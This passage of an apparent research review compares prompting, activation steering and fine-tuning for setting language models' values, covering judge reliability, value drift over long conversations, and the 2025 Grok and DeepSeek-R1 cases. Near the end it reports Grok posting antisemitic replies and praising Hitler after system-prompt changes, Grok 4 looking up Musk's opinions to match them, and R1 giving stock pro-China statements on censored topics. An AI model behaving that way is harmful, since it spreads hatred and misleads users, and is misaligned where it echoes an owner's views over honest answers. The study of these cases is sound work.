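Other researchers have found similar overlap. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* gives its main finding in its title, and Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 between vectors for four values in questions about climate policy. They corrected for the overlap with algebra. If two vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0.8, adding the first also moves the activations 0.8 units along the second. To move one unit along the first and none along the second, the software adds:

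2.78 d₁ − 2.22 d₂

The correction is exact for the activations, but it affected the text only modestly. Judge models rated the steered answer as emphasizing the target value more than the ordinary answer in 56.8% of comparisons, up from 55.2% without the correction. A steering vector with no effect would score 50%. Most of the improvement came from reducing emphasis on the other three values. That suits someone who wants one value to stand out, but strict compliance requires following all the relevant values at once.

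Some of the leakage may reflect how values are related. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that steering towards one human value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones.

### How certain the gains are

Adding steering to the values prompt raised strict compliance by 2.3 points on Qwen, 3.1 on Mistral and 12.1 on Phi. On Qwen, it turned 77 failing scenarios into passes and 59 passes into failures, for a net gain of 18 out of 800. The p-values were 0.108 for Qwen and 0.054 for Mistral, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Phi's gain is much clearer, with 155 scenarios fixed and 58 broken. But it depended on steering at layer 16 and disappeared at layer 27, which the team had expected to work best. They do not know why Phi gained so much more.

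Adding steering to the prompt hardly changed the total number of failed labels on Qwen, and per-value compliance was 89.4% with and without it. Steering only concentrated the failures in fewer answers. This improves strict compliance, the share of answers that follow every value, but would not matter to a company that counts every breach.

The choice of steering strength may also have inflated the results. Mittal and colleagues tried several strengths, and the peak scores in those trials match the test scores in the table, so they appear to have picked the best strength using the test scenarios. They gave the values prompt only one try. Strength matters a good deal. Mistral did best at 6, but at 12 its answers had degenerated and compliance was down to 36.4%.

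The judge model is another source of doubt, because it also helped select the pairs for VIAS. When a second judge, Mistral Small 24B, scored the same answers, baseline strict compliance was 44% to 47%, about 16 points lower. The gains over the values prompt were similar, at 1.8, 1.9 and 11.9 points. So the choice of judge heavily affects the absolute figures but seems to have fairly little effect on the comparison between methods.

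Human annotators did not agree well either. Two people who work in mid-sized and large organisations labelled 248 values in 60 answers and gave the same label 76.6% of the time. That is less impressive than it looks, because about 80% of the labels were "complies". Two people who chose "complies" at random 80% of the time would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

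κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.25 with each other, while the judge had a kappa of 0.40 with one and 0.43 with the other. The judge was thus no worse than a third annotator, but people disagree about whether an answer follows a value such as Competence or Proactivity, so a difference of two or three points in strict compliance means little.

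### Which values improved

Combining the values prompt with steering improved compliance with most values, and the gains were largest where the baseline was lowest. Innovation, Leadership and Competence started low, and on every model, steering recovered Innovation more often than any other value. Compliance fell for a few values, including Reliability on Mistral and Phi.

A better mark on Innovation can reflect only a small change in the answer, as one published example shows. In the scenario, an employee complains at a meeting that older managers struggle with new technology. With the values prompt alone, Qwen suggested training sessions and mentoring, and the judge marked Innovation as "unclear". With steering added, Qwen suggested a brainstorming session and said that it could lead to innovative ideas, and the judge marked Innovation as "complies". The judge was told to assess actions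 and ignore stated intentions, but the two answers seem to differ little except in the word "innovative".

In another scenario, an employee at a financial company asks how to exploit clients' personal data for profit. Phi refused, and the judge marked the answer as violating Innovation. With steering, Phi also refused but encouraged the employee to look for legal ways to improve the company's services, and that answer passed. Many compliance officers would accept the first answer. Some strict compliance failures therefore come from a questionable tag, and some of the gains come from answers that mention every item on the list.

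Competence is a better example. In a scenario where a team is stressed by a tight deadline, Qwen's prompted answer mentioned Competence in its first sentence but included nothing to address it. The steered answer added a step to check whether the team had the necessary skills and to fill any gaps.

### Prompting against activation steering

Earlier comparisons mostly favour prompting and show that steering can have drawbacks. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering matched prompting on personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 to prompting's 87.9. It did far worse at making the model imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, scoring 51.4 to prompting's 89.1. A steering vector can apparently shift the model's general manner but not supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

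Steering also made the answers worse. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, probably including steering strengths that no developer would use, so they may overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. Mittal and colleagues selected strengths at which the answers stayed fluent, but a judge's fluency rating would not show whether an answer still addressed the question.

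Steering also has difficulty with precise targets. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on targets at three levels of detail. For example, a model might have to express autonomy, express it as self-directed choice, or use the exact word "self-authored". Scores for meeting the target, following the user's instruction and fluency were combined into one figure between 0 and 4. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored about 3 at every level. Steering with a simple difference of averages, the kind of vector that VIAS uses, scored 2.76 on the broadest targets and 0.07 on the most exact ones. A travel company might therefore use steering to make its assistant more cautious in general, but not to enforce a rule about which hotels it may name.

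A newer kind of steering does much better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their version trains a small function λ that reads the activations at each token and decides how strongly to steer there:

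h' = h + α λ(h) v

At the same level of coherence, the best version expressed three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, slightly more strongly than prompting did on two Llama models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 83.9, compared with 71.6 for prompting.

For instructions about answer format, they also combined steering with a prompt. The table gives the share of instructions followed and the coherence of the answers, out of 100, for one of the single-layer steering methods.

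| Model | Followed, prompt alone | Followed, prompt and steering | Coherence, prompt alone | Coherence, prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

This agrees with the VIAS result that adding steering to a prompt helps, but the gains here are much larger. Coherence fell on every model, though only slightly on the largest. Most of this evidence comes from single questions and answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that nearly all evaluations of steering use this format, so how steering behaves in a long conversation is less clear.

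### From small open models to closed ones

A developer who rents a closed model can use the values prompt but not the steering or the LoRA training. The VIAS experiment cannot show whether the prompt alone would do better on a strong closed model than on these small ones, since the prompt's effect varied even among its three models, from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 1.

Model size can affect how methods compare. On a benchmark of 500 varied concepts, Heyman and Vandeputte report that prompting Gemma 2 2B scored 0.73 out of 2 and LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.64. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.08 and LoRA scored 0.60. The concepts differed between the two models, but prompting seems to have benefited from the larger model while LoRA did not. A comparison on a small model may therefore understate what a prompt can do on a much larger one.

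The gap between following one rule and following several appears in closed models. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 30 imaginary companies, put each company's rules in a system prompt, and tested nine models on 900 requests that involved two or more rules. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which now have successors. In one example, a user with diabetes asks about lunch options from a chatbot that is allowed to describe products but not to give personal medical advice. The right answer gives the product information and leaves out the advice.

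For five of the models, the team also tested each rule separately. Error rates were 2.4% to 4.2% for single rules and 15.9% to 49.3% when the same rules applied together. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate on the combined requests, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 18.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 27.0%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest. A human check showed that the judge model missed about 30% of the errors but seldom reported false ones, so the true rates are probably higher.

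The combined requests involved 2.6 rules on average. If failures were independent, a 4.2% error rate on each rule would produce errors in only about 10% of these requests. The actual rates were well above that, whereas the small models on PROTECT did slightly better than independence predicts. This is probably because the tests differ. An answer can usually satisfy PROTECT's values by addressing each one in turn, while Liu and colleagues chose rules that call for opposite actions, such as giving one piece of information and withholding another. They also designed the requests to expose mistakes, so ordinary customers would see fewer errors. Still, in 1,000 real chatbot exchanges that people had labelled, nearly half involved more than one rule, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong.

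Given these results, a closed model with a good values prompt will probably follow each value well individually but still fail a fair share of requests that involve several. Liu and colleagues tested only prompts, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning the same model would do better. The error rates of GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5 7B are also not directly comparable, because the two models were tested with different rules and judges.

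PROTECT is public, so a developer could fill part of the gap by running its 800 test scenarios on a closed model, once with the neutral prompt and once with the values prompt, which would take only 1,600 requests. When a judge model finds that an answer misses a value, the developer could also send a second request that names the value and asks for a revision. The typical failing answer on PROTECT misses only one or two values, so this might recover some of the improvement that steering produces on open models, but none of these studies tested it.

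## Which values a prompt can shift, and for how long

In the tests on workplace values, a prompt helped much more with some values than with others, and the models answered each question only once. A real assistant may have to follow its instructions through a long conversation with someone who wants something else. Three studies from 2026 examined how far prompts shift particular values and how long the effect lasts. Prompts shifted most values, including several that one team had said would need training. In longer conversations the effect often faded, and models tended to return to the values they had favoured before the prompt.

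### Schwartz's ten values

All three studies use a list of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes them by the goal behind each one.

| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
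| Achievement | Personal success through competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from actions that upset or harm others | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural or religious customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
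| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Someone who leaves a steady job to work independently, for example, gives up some security for self-direction. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites evidence for the theory from 82 countries.

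Neither side of such a conflict is wrong in itself. A bank might want its assistant to emphasise security, while a careers service might prefer self-direction. Steering a model towards safety or honesty is different because hardly any developer wants the opposite.

### A rule for choosing the cheapest method

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose a way to decide which values justify the expense of training. They tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and the team converted the answers into a score for each of Schwartz's values. They then measured how far each score moved after a prompt aimed at the value, after an instruction to reason step by step, after SFT and after DPO. The shift produced by method m is:

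Δ_m = | v_m − v_original |

Here v_original is the model's score with no intervention, and v_m is its score with method m. The rule is to try the methods in order of increasing cost, starting with the prompt, then reasoning, then fine-tuning, and to stop at the first whose shift reaches a threshold τ. If none does, the recommended next step is continued pretraining, which is further training on a large body of ordinary text.

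The team based τ on the typical difference between countries in the survey, so a shift counts only if it is about that large. They don't report the number, but their results narrow it down. A prompt moved Llama's Conformity by 0.263, which was enough to count, and its Universalism by 0.240, which was not. Reasoning moved it by 0.366, so under the rule, reasoning was the method for Universalism.

Testing ten values on two models gave 20 cases. The team assigned 12 to prompting, 2 to reasoning, 5 to fine-tuning and 1 to continued pretraining. One of their tables puts Llama's Stimulation under prompting instead of fine-tuning, which would make the counts 13 for prompting and 4 for fine-tuning. They conclude that most values respond to a prompt, but that prompting is futile for deeply rooted ones such as Power and Tradition.

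### Do some values need training?

The table shows the shifts for the five cases assigned to fine-tuning and for Qwen's Tradition, which the team assigned to continued pretraining. The last column shows the shift a prompt produced in a second test on new data.

| Model and value | Prompt | Reasoning | SFT | DPO | Prompt, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Power | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.495 | 0.335 |
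| Llama, Stimulation | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Llama, Tradition | 0.203 | 0.323 | 0.551 | 0.358 | 0.191 |
| Qwen, Power | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | 0.335 | 0.330 |
| Qwen, Stimulation | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| Qwen, Tradition | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.093 | 0.194 |

At a threshold of about 0.25, none of the first five cases needed training. A prompt was enough for three of them, and reasoning was enough for Llama's Power and Tradition. The team assigned these cases to fine-tuning under an extra criterion, "deep dominance", which applies when training moves a value much further than a prompt does. This is a reason to train if a developer wants a very large change, but it does not show that prompting is ineffective.

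Qwen's Tradition is the only case where both the prompt and reasoning fell short, and fine-tuning fell short there too. The team recommends continued pretraining by default for values that nothing else moved, but reports no result showing that it would work.

Other parts of the paper also suggest that a prompt can move Power. In one demonstration, a prompt raised Qwen's Power score from 0.44 to the target of 0.85. In another experiment, the team gave models descriptions of situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and rank. Power, Stimulation and Hedonism were among the values that shifted most, while Universalism and Benevolence hardly moved.

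The team tested their rule on new data from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety. They checked whether the method they had assigned to each value was the least demanding one that worked. It was in 14 of the 20 cases, including all 12 assigned to prompting, but in only 1 of the 5 assigned to fine-tuning. In the other four, a prompt was enough. A developer who always predicted that a prompt would be enough would have been right in 17 cases.

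The figure of 17 may slightly overstate how often a prompt is enough, because the second test seems to have used a lower threshold. A shift of 0.215 counted as sufficient in that test, although 0.240 had not been enough before. With the original threshold, a prompt would have been enough in 13 to 15 cases. All four disputed cases clear both thresholds easily.

In the second test, only DPO was sufficient for Llama's Tradition and Security, where the prompt narrowly missed the cutoff at 0.191 and 0.197. But all 20 DPO figures are identical to those from the first test, so the team probably did not measure DPO again. These two cases are weak evidence that training was necessary.

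### How much the scores can show

The scores are too coarse for small differences to mean much. Every shift in Power is the size we would expect if the score averaged just two questions with four possible answers each. If so, Llama's shift of 0.165 means that one answer moved by one step, say from "not very important" to "rather important". It seems premature to call a value deeply rooted on that basis.

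It is also unclear whether the questions measure the right values. Five language models voted on which of Schwartz's values each survey question reflects. For a question about how important friends are to the respondent, all five chose Stimulation and Conformity. Benevolence, which concerns people close to oneself, seems a more natural choice.

The formula for the shift also ignores direction, so a method that lowered the Tradition score when the developer wanted to raise it would pass the test just as easily. The figures therefore show how much a score can change, not how reliably a developer can bring it to a chosen level.

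With those reservations, the results suggest that SFT is the stronger tool. It moved the score further than a prompt in 15 of the 20 cases. The average shift on Llama was 0.63 with SFT and 0.36 with a prompt, and on Qwen it was 0.49 and 0.42. DPO beat the prompt on eight of Llama's values but on only two of Qwen's. However, a developer may not want a large shift, and training can also change values the developer did not target.

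The ranking of methods by computation is less fixed than the rule implies. By the team's own formulas, processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Training on a million tokens therefore takes about as much computation as generating 200 extra tokens of reasoning for each of 15,000 answers. For a busy assistant, training once could soon take less computation than having the model reason before every answer, although a prompt would still take less than either.

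### Prompted values in closed models

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on ten models, four of them closed: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four now have successors. The prompts told the model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. The tests covered 500 questions and 32 values drawn from Schwartz's theory and three other lists.

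To score an answer, a judge model ranked it against five texts whose scores on the value were already known, and repeated this with two more sets of texts. Software then found the score that best explained the rankings. For a pair of texts with scores u and s, the model behind this calculation is:

P(first ranks above second) = exp(u) / ( exp(u) + exp(s) )

A text that scores one point higher than another should thus rank above it about 73% of the time. Kim and colleagues preferred rankings because direct ratings were unstable. When several models rated the same text, they disagreed 48% of the time on whether it supported or opposed the value, compared with 29% for rankings.

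Prompts shifted some models' values much more than others'. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models shifted the most in both directions, and GPT-4.1 was in the middle. Claude 4 Sonnet and the open model Phi-4 shifted the least, especially when prompted to reject Benevolence or Universalism.

In one question, models had to choose between giving money to charity and keeping it for a personal luxury. The prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them. GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the money. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the role, Phi-4 suggested splitting the money, and Qwen3 32B gave it all to charity. The provider's training limits how far a prompt can shift a model's values, so a developer who rents a model has to find that limit, which may change with the next version.

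Across the ten models, prompts to value Hedonism also worked, but prompts to reject it had little effect. Security moved mostly downwards, because the models already endorsed it so strongly that it had little room to rise. Conformity hardly moved in either direction.

However, a value that one prompt fails to shift may shift with another. In a smaller test, a prompt to reject Conformity left the average score at +4.7 on a scale from −10 to 10. When the prompt instead named Conformity's two parts, obeying rules and not upsetting other people, the score fell to −1.7. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have called some values resistant that a better prompt would have shifted.

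Kim and colleagues also gave models five values at once, at different strengths. The value marked as strongest largely determined the answer, and values marked for rejection mostly became weaker without reversing. When two values were opposites, models tended to favour one and neglect the other, so a company that lists both security and self-direction in a prompt may get only one of them.

### Ten-turn conversations

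The tests described so far measured a prompt's effect on separate answers. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) instead used ten-turn conversations in which Gemma 4 31B played the user and the assistant was Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B.

The team wrote ten scenarios. Five set self-direction against security, such as a choice between a stable job and a freer but less predictable one. The other five set universalism against power, such as whether to share information that gives one's own team an advantage. There were seven conditions:

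- In one, neither side had instructions to favour a value.
- In two, only the user pushed, once towards each value.
- In the remaining four, the team steered the assistant towards one of the values while the user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one.

They steered the assistant in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt. In the second method, a judge model read each answer and, if the assistant was drifting, inserted a reminder, worded more firmly for strong drift. The third was activation steering with a vector v. The fourth adjusted the strength of the steering to the current activations h:

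α' = α / ( 1 + exp(h · v) )

The strength falls to 12% of α when h already points along v, with h · v at 2, and is 88% of α when h · v is −2.

The team tested three conditions without steering and four with it, using all four methods for each steered condition, for a total of 19 combinations. Across ten scenarios and three models, that makes 570 configurations, each run five times.

### Measuring values inside the model

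Liscio and colleagues scored the conversations with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads values from a model's activations:

s = Wh + b

The vector s contains a score for each of the ten values. The team trained W and b on about 67,000 texts that people or models had labelled with Schwartz's values. After each turn they ran the conversation through the model again without any steering, so the vector they had added could not distort the reading directly. They then put the scores on a common scale and subtracted one from the other:

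A_t = z_a − z_b

In this formula, z_a is the score for the value the model favours by default, and z_b is the score for the opposite value. A positive A_t means the conversation at turn t leans towards the default value.

The probe is only moderately accurate. On labelled texts, its scores had a rank correlation with the labels of about 0.75 for security but only 0.24 to 0.30 for power, where 1 is perfect. The team did not check the probe's scores for conversations against human judgements. A change in A_t also does not show which of the two values moved. Changes within one model are more reliable than exact figures, and the results for self-direction and security are more reliable than those for universalism and power.

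### The original leaning usually prevailed

Without instructions, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. Also steering the assistant in the same direction as the user added little in most cases, although prompts had some extra effect on the 70B model.

When the user and the assistant's steering conflicted, the side that matched the model's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. Whether that side was the user or the assistant made no systematic difference. A system prompt favouring security would therefore probably lose to a user who wants independence, while one favouring self-direction would probably prevail over a cautious user.

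"Prevailed" here means only that A_t was positive on average. A model whose score fell from 1.5 to 0.2 under pressure would still count, even though it had lost most of its original leaning. The 39 cases therefore show that steering seldom reversed a preference, but it may still have weakened some.

This fits the finding of Kim and colleagues that Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 barely changed when prompted to reject Benevolence. It also suggests that, before choosing a method, a developer can ask the model some typical questions without a system prompt to see which values its answers favour. If the model already favours the company's values, a prompt mainly has to preserve them.

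### A strong start that faded

In one set of conversations, a system prompt told Qwen3 14B to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. The instruction matched the model's leaning, so the model should have been easy to steer. A_t was 2.10 on the first turn, indicating a strong preference for self-direction, but it dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there until the end.

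Under the same conditions, Llama 3.1 70B fell gradually from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. All three models had positive averages, so each would count as a success in an evaluation based on the average. Qwen would have ranked highest in a test of the first answer alone.

The timing of Qwen's drop suggests that it was not simply forgetting the instruction. The opening message was the same in every condition, so the user model could first push on the second turn, which is when the score fell. But part of the fall had nothing to do with the conflict, since Qwen's score dropped by 1.96 between the first and last turns in this condition and by 0.87 in conversations where nobody had instructions to favour either value.

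The topic of conversation also affects A_t. In one published example without steering, Llama 3.1 70B began with a balanced answer about leaving a stable job, and A_t was 0.02. By the seventh turn the conversation had moved to boredom and purpose, and A_t had risen to 1.38. When the user later worried about an empty bank account, the model suggested setting a financial floor, and A_t fell to −0.22. Because the topic had changed, this fall does not necessarily mean the model had abandoned self-direction.

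### Whether reminders help

A developer could respond to fading by repeating the instruction. The table shows the change in A_t from the first turn to the last when the system prompt told the assistant to favour the value it did not originally prefer. A positive figure means the model drifted back towards its original leaning.

| Instructed value and model | User agrees, prompt only | User agrees, reminders | User disagrees, prompt only | User disagrees, reminders |
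|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, Qwen3 14B | +0.41 | +0.13 | +1.30 | +1.29 |
| Power, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.15 | +0.18 | +1.44 | +0.71 |
| Power, Llama 3.1 70B | +0.94 | +0.56 | +1.53 | +0.50 |
| Security, Qwen3 14B | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Security, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.25 | +1.04 | +1.56 | +0.98 |
| Security, Llama 3.1 70B | +0.89 | +0.92 | +1.35 | +0.30 |

With only a system prompt, both Llama models drifted back by about a point or more, even when the user agreed with the instruction. In the conversations about power where the user agreed, the 8B model started on the side of power but had crossed to universalism by the seventh turn. With reminders, it stayed on the side of power throughout.

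The reminders were much less effective for security when the user agreed, and hardly changed the drift of either Llama model. Liscio and colleagues conclude that for self-direction and security, the reminders worked no better than a plain system prompt. That seems slightly harsh, since they reduced the drift on all three models when the user disagreed. But a smaller drift does not guarantee a better final answer, because the answer also depends on where the conversation started.

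Activation steering was less likely to wear off, but it could make the text incoherent. When the team steered Llama 3.1 8B towards security and the user agreed, a judge model rated the coherence of its answers at 28.5 out of 100, compared with 92.8 for the system prompt. The adjustable version scored 74.1. In one conversation, the 70B model was fluent for four turns and then kept repeating "lack of". A developer would notice this failure at once, but might miss drift under a system prompt because the assistant still writes fluently.

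Reminders are only text, so a developer can use them with a closed model, but they require an extra call to a judge after each answer. With Claude Fable 5.2, changing the system prompt mid-conversation can cause errors, so the developer could put the reminder beside the user's next message instead, though the model may then give it less weight.

### Decay over 100 turns

Kim and colleagues tested whether a prompted value fades when nobody argues against it. They told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to strongly value or strongly reject Benevolence, giving the instruction only on the first turn. Each model then answered 100 questions from a values questionnaire in a single conversation. They shuffled the questions and ran the conversation 50 times for each instruction.

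In both directions, the answers gradually drifted towards neutral. The instruction to reject Benevolence wore off slightly faster, as one would expect if the models already leaned towards Benevolence. The questions were in random order, so the decline was not due to harder questions coming later.

One likely reason is that the instruction makes up a shrinking share of the text the model is working from. If an instruction has 50 tokens and each question and answer adds 150, the instruction is a quarter of the text after one turn and about 0.3% after 100. That text also includes the model's earlier answers, so an answer that follows the instruction only weakly may make later answers more likely to do the same.

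The test probably overstates the problem for a company that uses a system prompt. The instruction came in the first turn of the conversation, and providers train models to give system prompts more weight than ordinary messages. Also, few customers ask an assistant 100 questions in a row. But Liscio and colleagues used system prompts and still found substantial drift within ten turns, so testing single answers is not enough for an assistant that holds conversations.

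### What a matching test of fine-tuning would need

One would expect a fine-tuned value to last longer than a prompted one, because the changed weights affect every token in the same way, however long the conversation. The 39 cases in which the original leaning prevailed support this, since that leaning came from training. But developers trained these models on far more data than a customer would use for a LoRA. Even an original leaning can weaken, as Qwen's did without any pressure against it.

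None of these three studies put a fine-tuned model through a long conversation. A fair comparison would start with two copies of the same open-weight model, one with a values prompt and one fine-tuned towards the same value. Both should express the value equally strongly on the first turn, since a model that starts higher has further to fall. A third, unmodified copy would show how much drift happens anyway. If A_t is the score of the prompted or fine-tuned copy and B_t is the score of the unmodified one, the share of the original effect that remains at turn t is:

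R_t = (A_t − B_t) / (A_1 − B_1)

Suppose the prompted copy falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over ten turns while the unmodified copy falls from 1.2 to 0.3. The prompted copy keeps a quarter of its raw score, and R is also 0.25, so the prompt has lost most of its effect. If the unmodified copy had instead fallen to −0.3, R would be 1, and the prompt would have kept its full effect.

The experimenters could not simply reuse the probe from *Model vs. User*, because fine-tuning changes the activations and a probe trained on the original model might give wrong readings on the new one. A separate model could instead score the text that all three copies produce, with people checking a sample. The simulated user should push each copy in both directions, in scenarios that the training data did not cover.

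The result could depend on the training data. Single questions and answers contain no examples of a user who keeps objecting, so a model fine-tuned on them might abandon the value as quickly as a prompted one. The comparison should therefore include a second copy, fine-tuned on whole conversations in which the assistant keeps to the value when the user keeps objecting.

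## Two deployed models whose values were changed: Grok by instructions, DeepSeek-R1 by retraining

In 2025, two companies changed the values of models already in public use. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rewrote the instructions for its chatbot Grok, and the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that China censors. Grok's new instructions took effect almost at once, and xAI withdrew the worst of them within a day, after Grok had praised Hitler. Perplexity's retraining stopped the model from refusing these questions in English, but some of the censorship remained in Chinese and returned in a compressed version of the model.

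### Grok's instructions in July 2025

When a user on the social network X tags the Grok account in a post, the model writes a public reply based on its system prompt and the posts in the thread. The episode shows how much instructions can do, but it is not a case of an outside customer steering a model whose weights it can't access, because xAI holds Grok's weights and could have retrained the model instead.

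Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and on July 4 he announced that xAI had improved it. On July 6, xAI added two instructions to Grok's system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The first was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. The second was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Both were in the version of the prompt that xAI publishes.

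A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated some of the code around the model and the update brought back a set of instructions that the company had retired. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. on July 8.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes Grok's posts that day. A troll account with the surname Steinberg had insulted children who died in a Texas flood. Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and when another asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game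 character. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into more such posts. That afternoon Grok stopped writing text replies, and xAI began deleting the posts. xAI also removed the line about political incorrectness that day.

xAI had already had trouble with Grok's prompt in May. The Decoder (2025) reports that an "unauthorized modification" in the early hours of May 14 made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, which it did even in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI restored the old prompt, promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and said that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

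### xAI's explanation and the doubts about it

xAI blamed the retired instructions and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. Its engineers removed instructions one after another to see which ones mattered, and traced the behaviour to three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" and go along with whatever views were already in the thread. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

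This explanation of the trigger is plausible. An instruction to match a thread's tone is harmless when the thread is about football, but many of Grok's worst replies came in threads where users were already inviting hatred. xAI apparently didn't think the published line about political incorrectness was the main problem, because it soon put a version of it back. In the new wording, xAI asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

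But the published line did have its own effect. The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok's prompt, and The Decoder summarises the results. Before the July 6 change, Grok answered that right-wing political violence was more frequent than left-wing violence, and afterwards it answered the opposite. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Prompts had similarly uneven effects in the experiments with Schwartz's values.

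The model itself probably played a part, since three fairly mild lines were enough to make it praise Hitler. xAI's tests of Grok with and without those lines show that it would not have failed in this way without them, but another model given the same lines might have refused. Liscio and colleagues found that models in ten-turn conversations usually kept to the side of a value conflict that their training favoured, so a model firmly trained against antisemitism would probably resist an instruction about tone. Experts told Czopek that Grok's training, which included posts from X, probably contributed. xAI has published little about its training data or alignment methods, so outsiders can't confirm this.

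Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, also did something that its official prompt did not tell it to do, according to The Decoder. On contested topics such as immigration, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said that the model identified itself as xAI's product, so it looked for the company's or Musk's position and tried to match it. The company said it intended to correct this in the model itself, but it first changed the prompt again. The programmer Simon Willison found the new line on GitHub. It required Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis".

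### How Perplexity made R1 1776

DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion weights, in January 2025. The company trained censorship into those weights. In DeepSeek's own app, server filters also interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Running the model elsewhere avoids the filters but not the trained censorship.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined this censorship using 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused outright on only 2.7% of them. On the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

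Perplexity released its retrained version in February 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describe the process. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity trained a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and used it to pick out about 40,000 prompts. It then collected factual answers, with the reasoning behind them, and trained R1 on the results. The company said good answers were among the hardest things to find and did not disclose where it got them.

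Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the test but does not give the figures of 300 and 40,000. Human annotators and judge models checked answers to more than 1,000 examples in several languages for evasive or "overly sanitized" replies. Perplexity reports that the model remained fully uncensored on this test and performed as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

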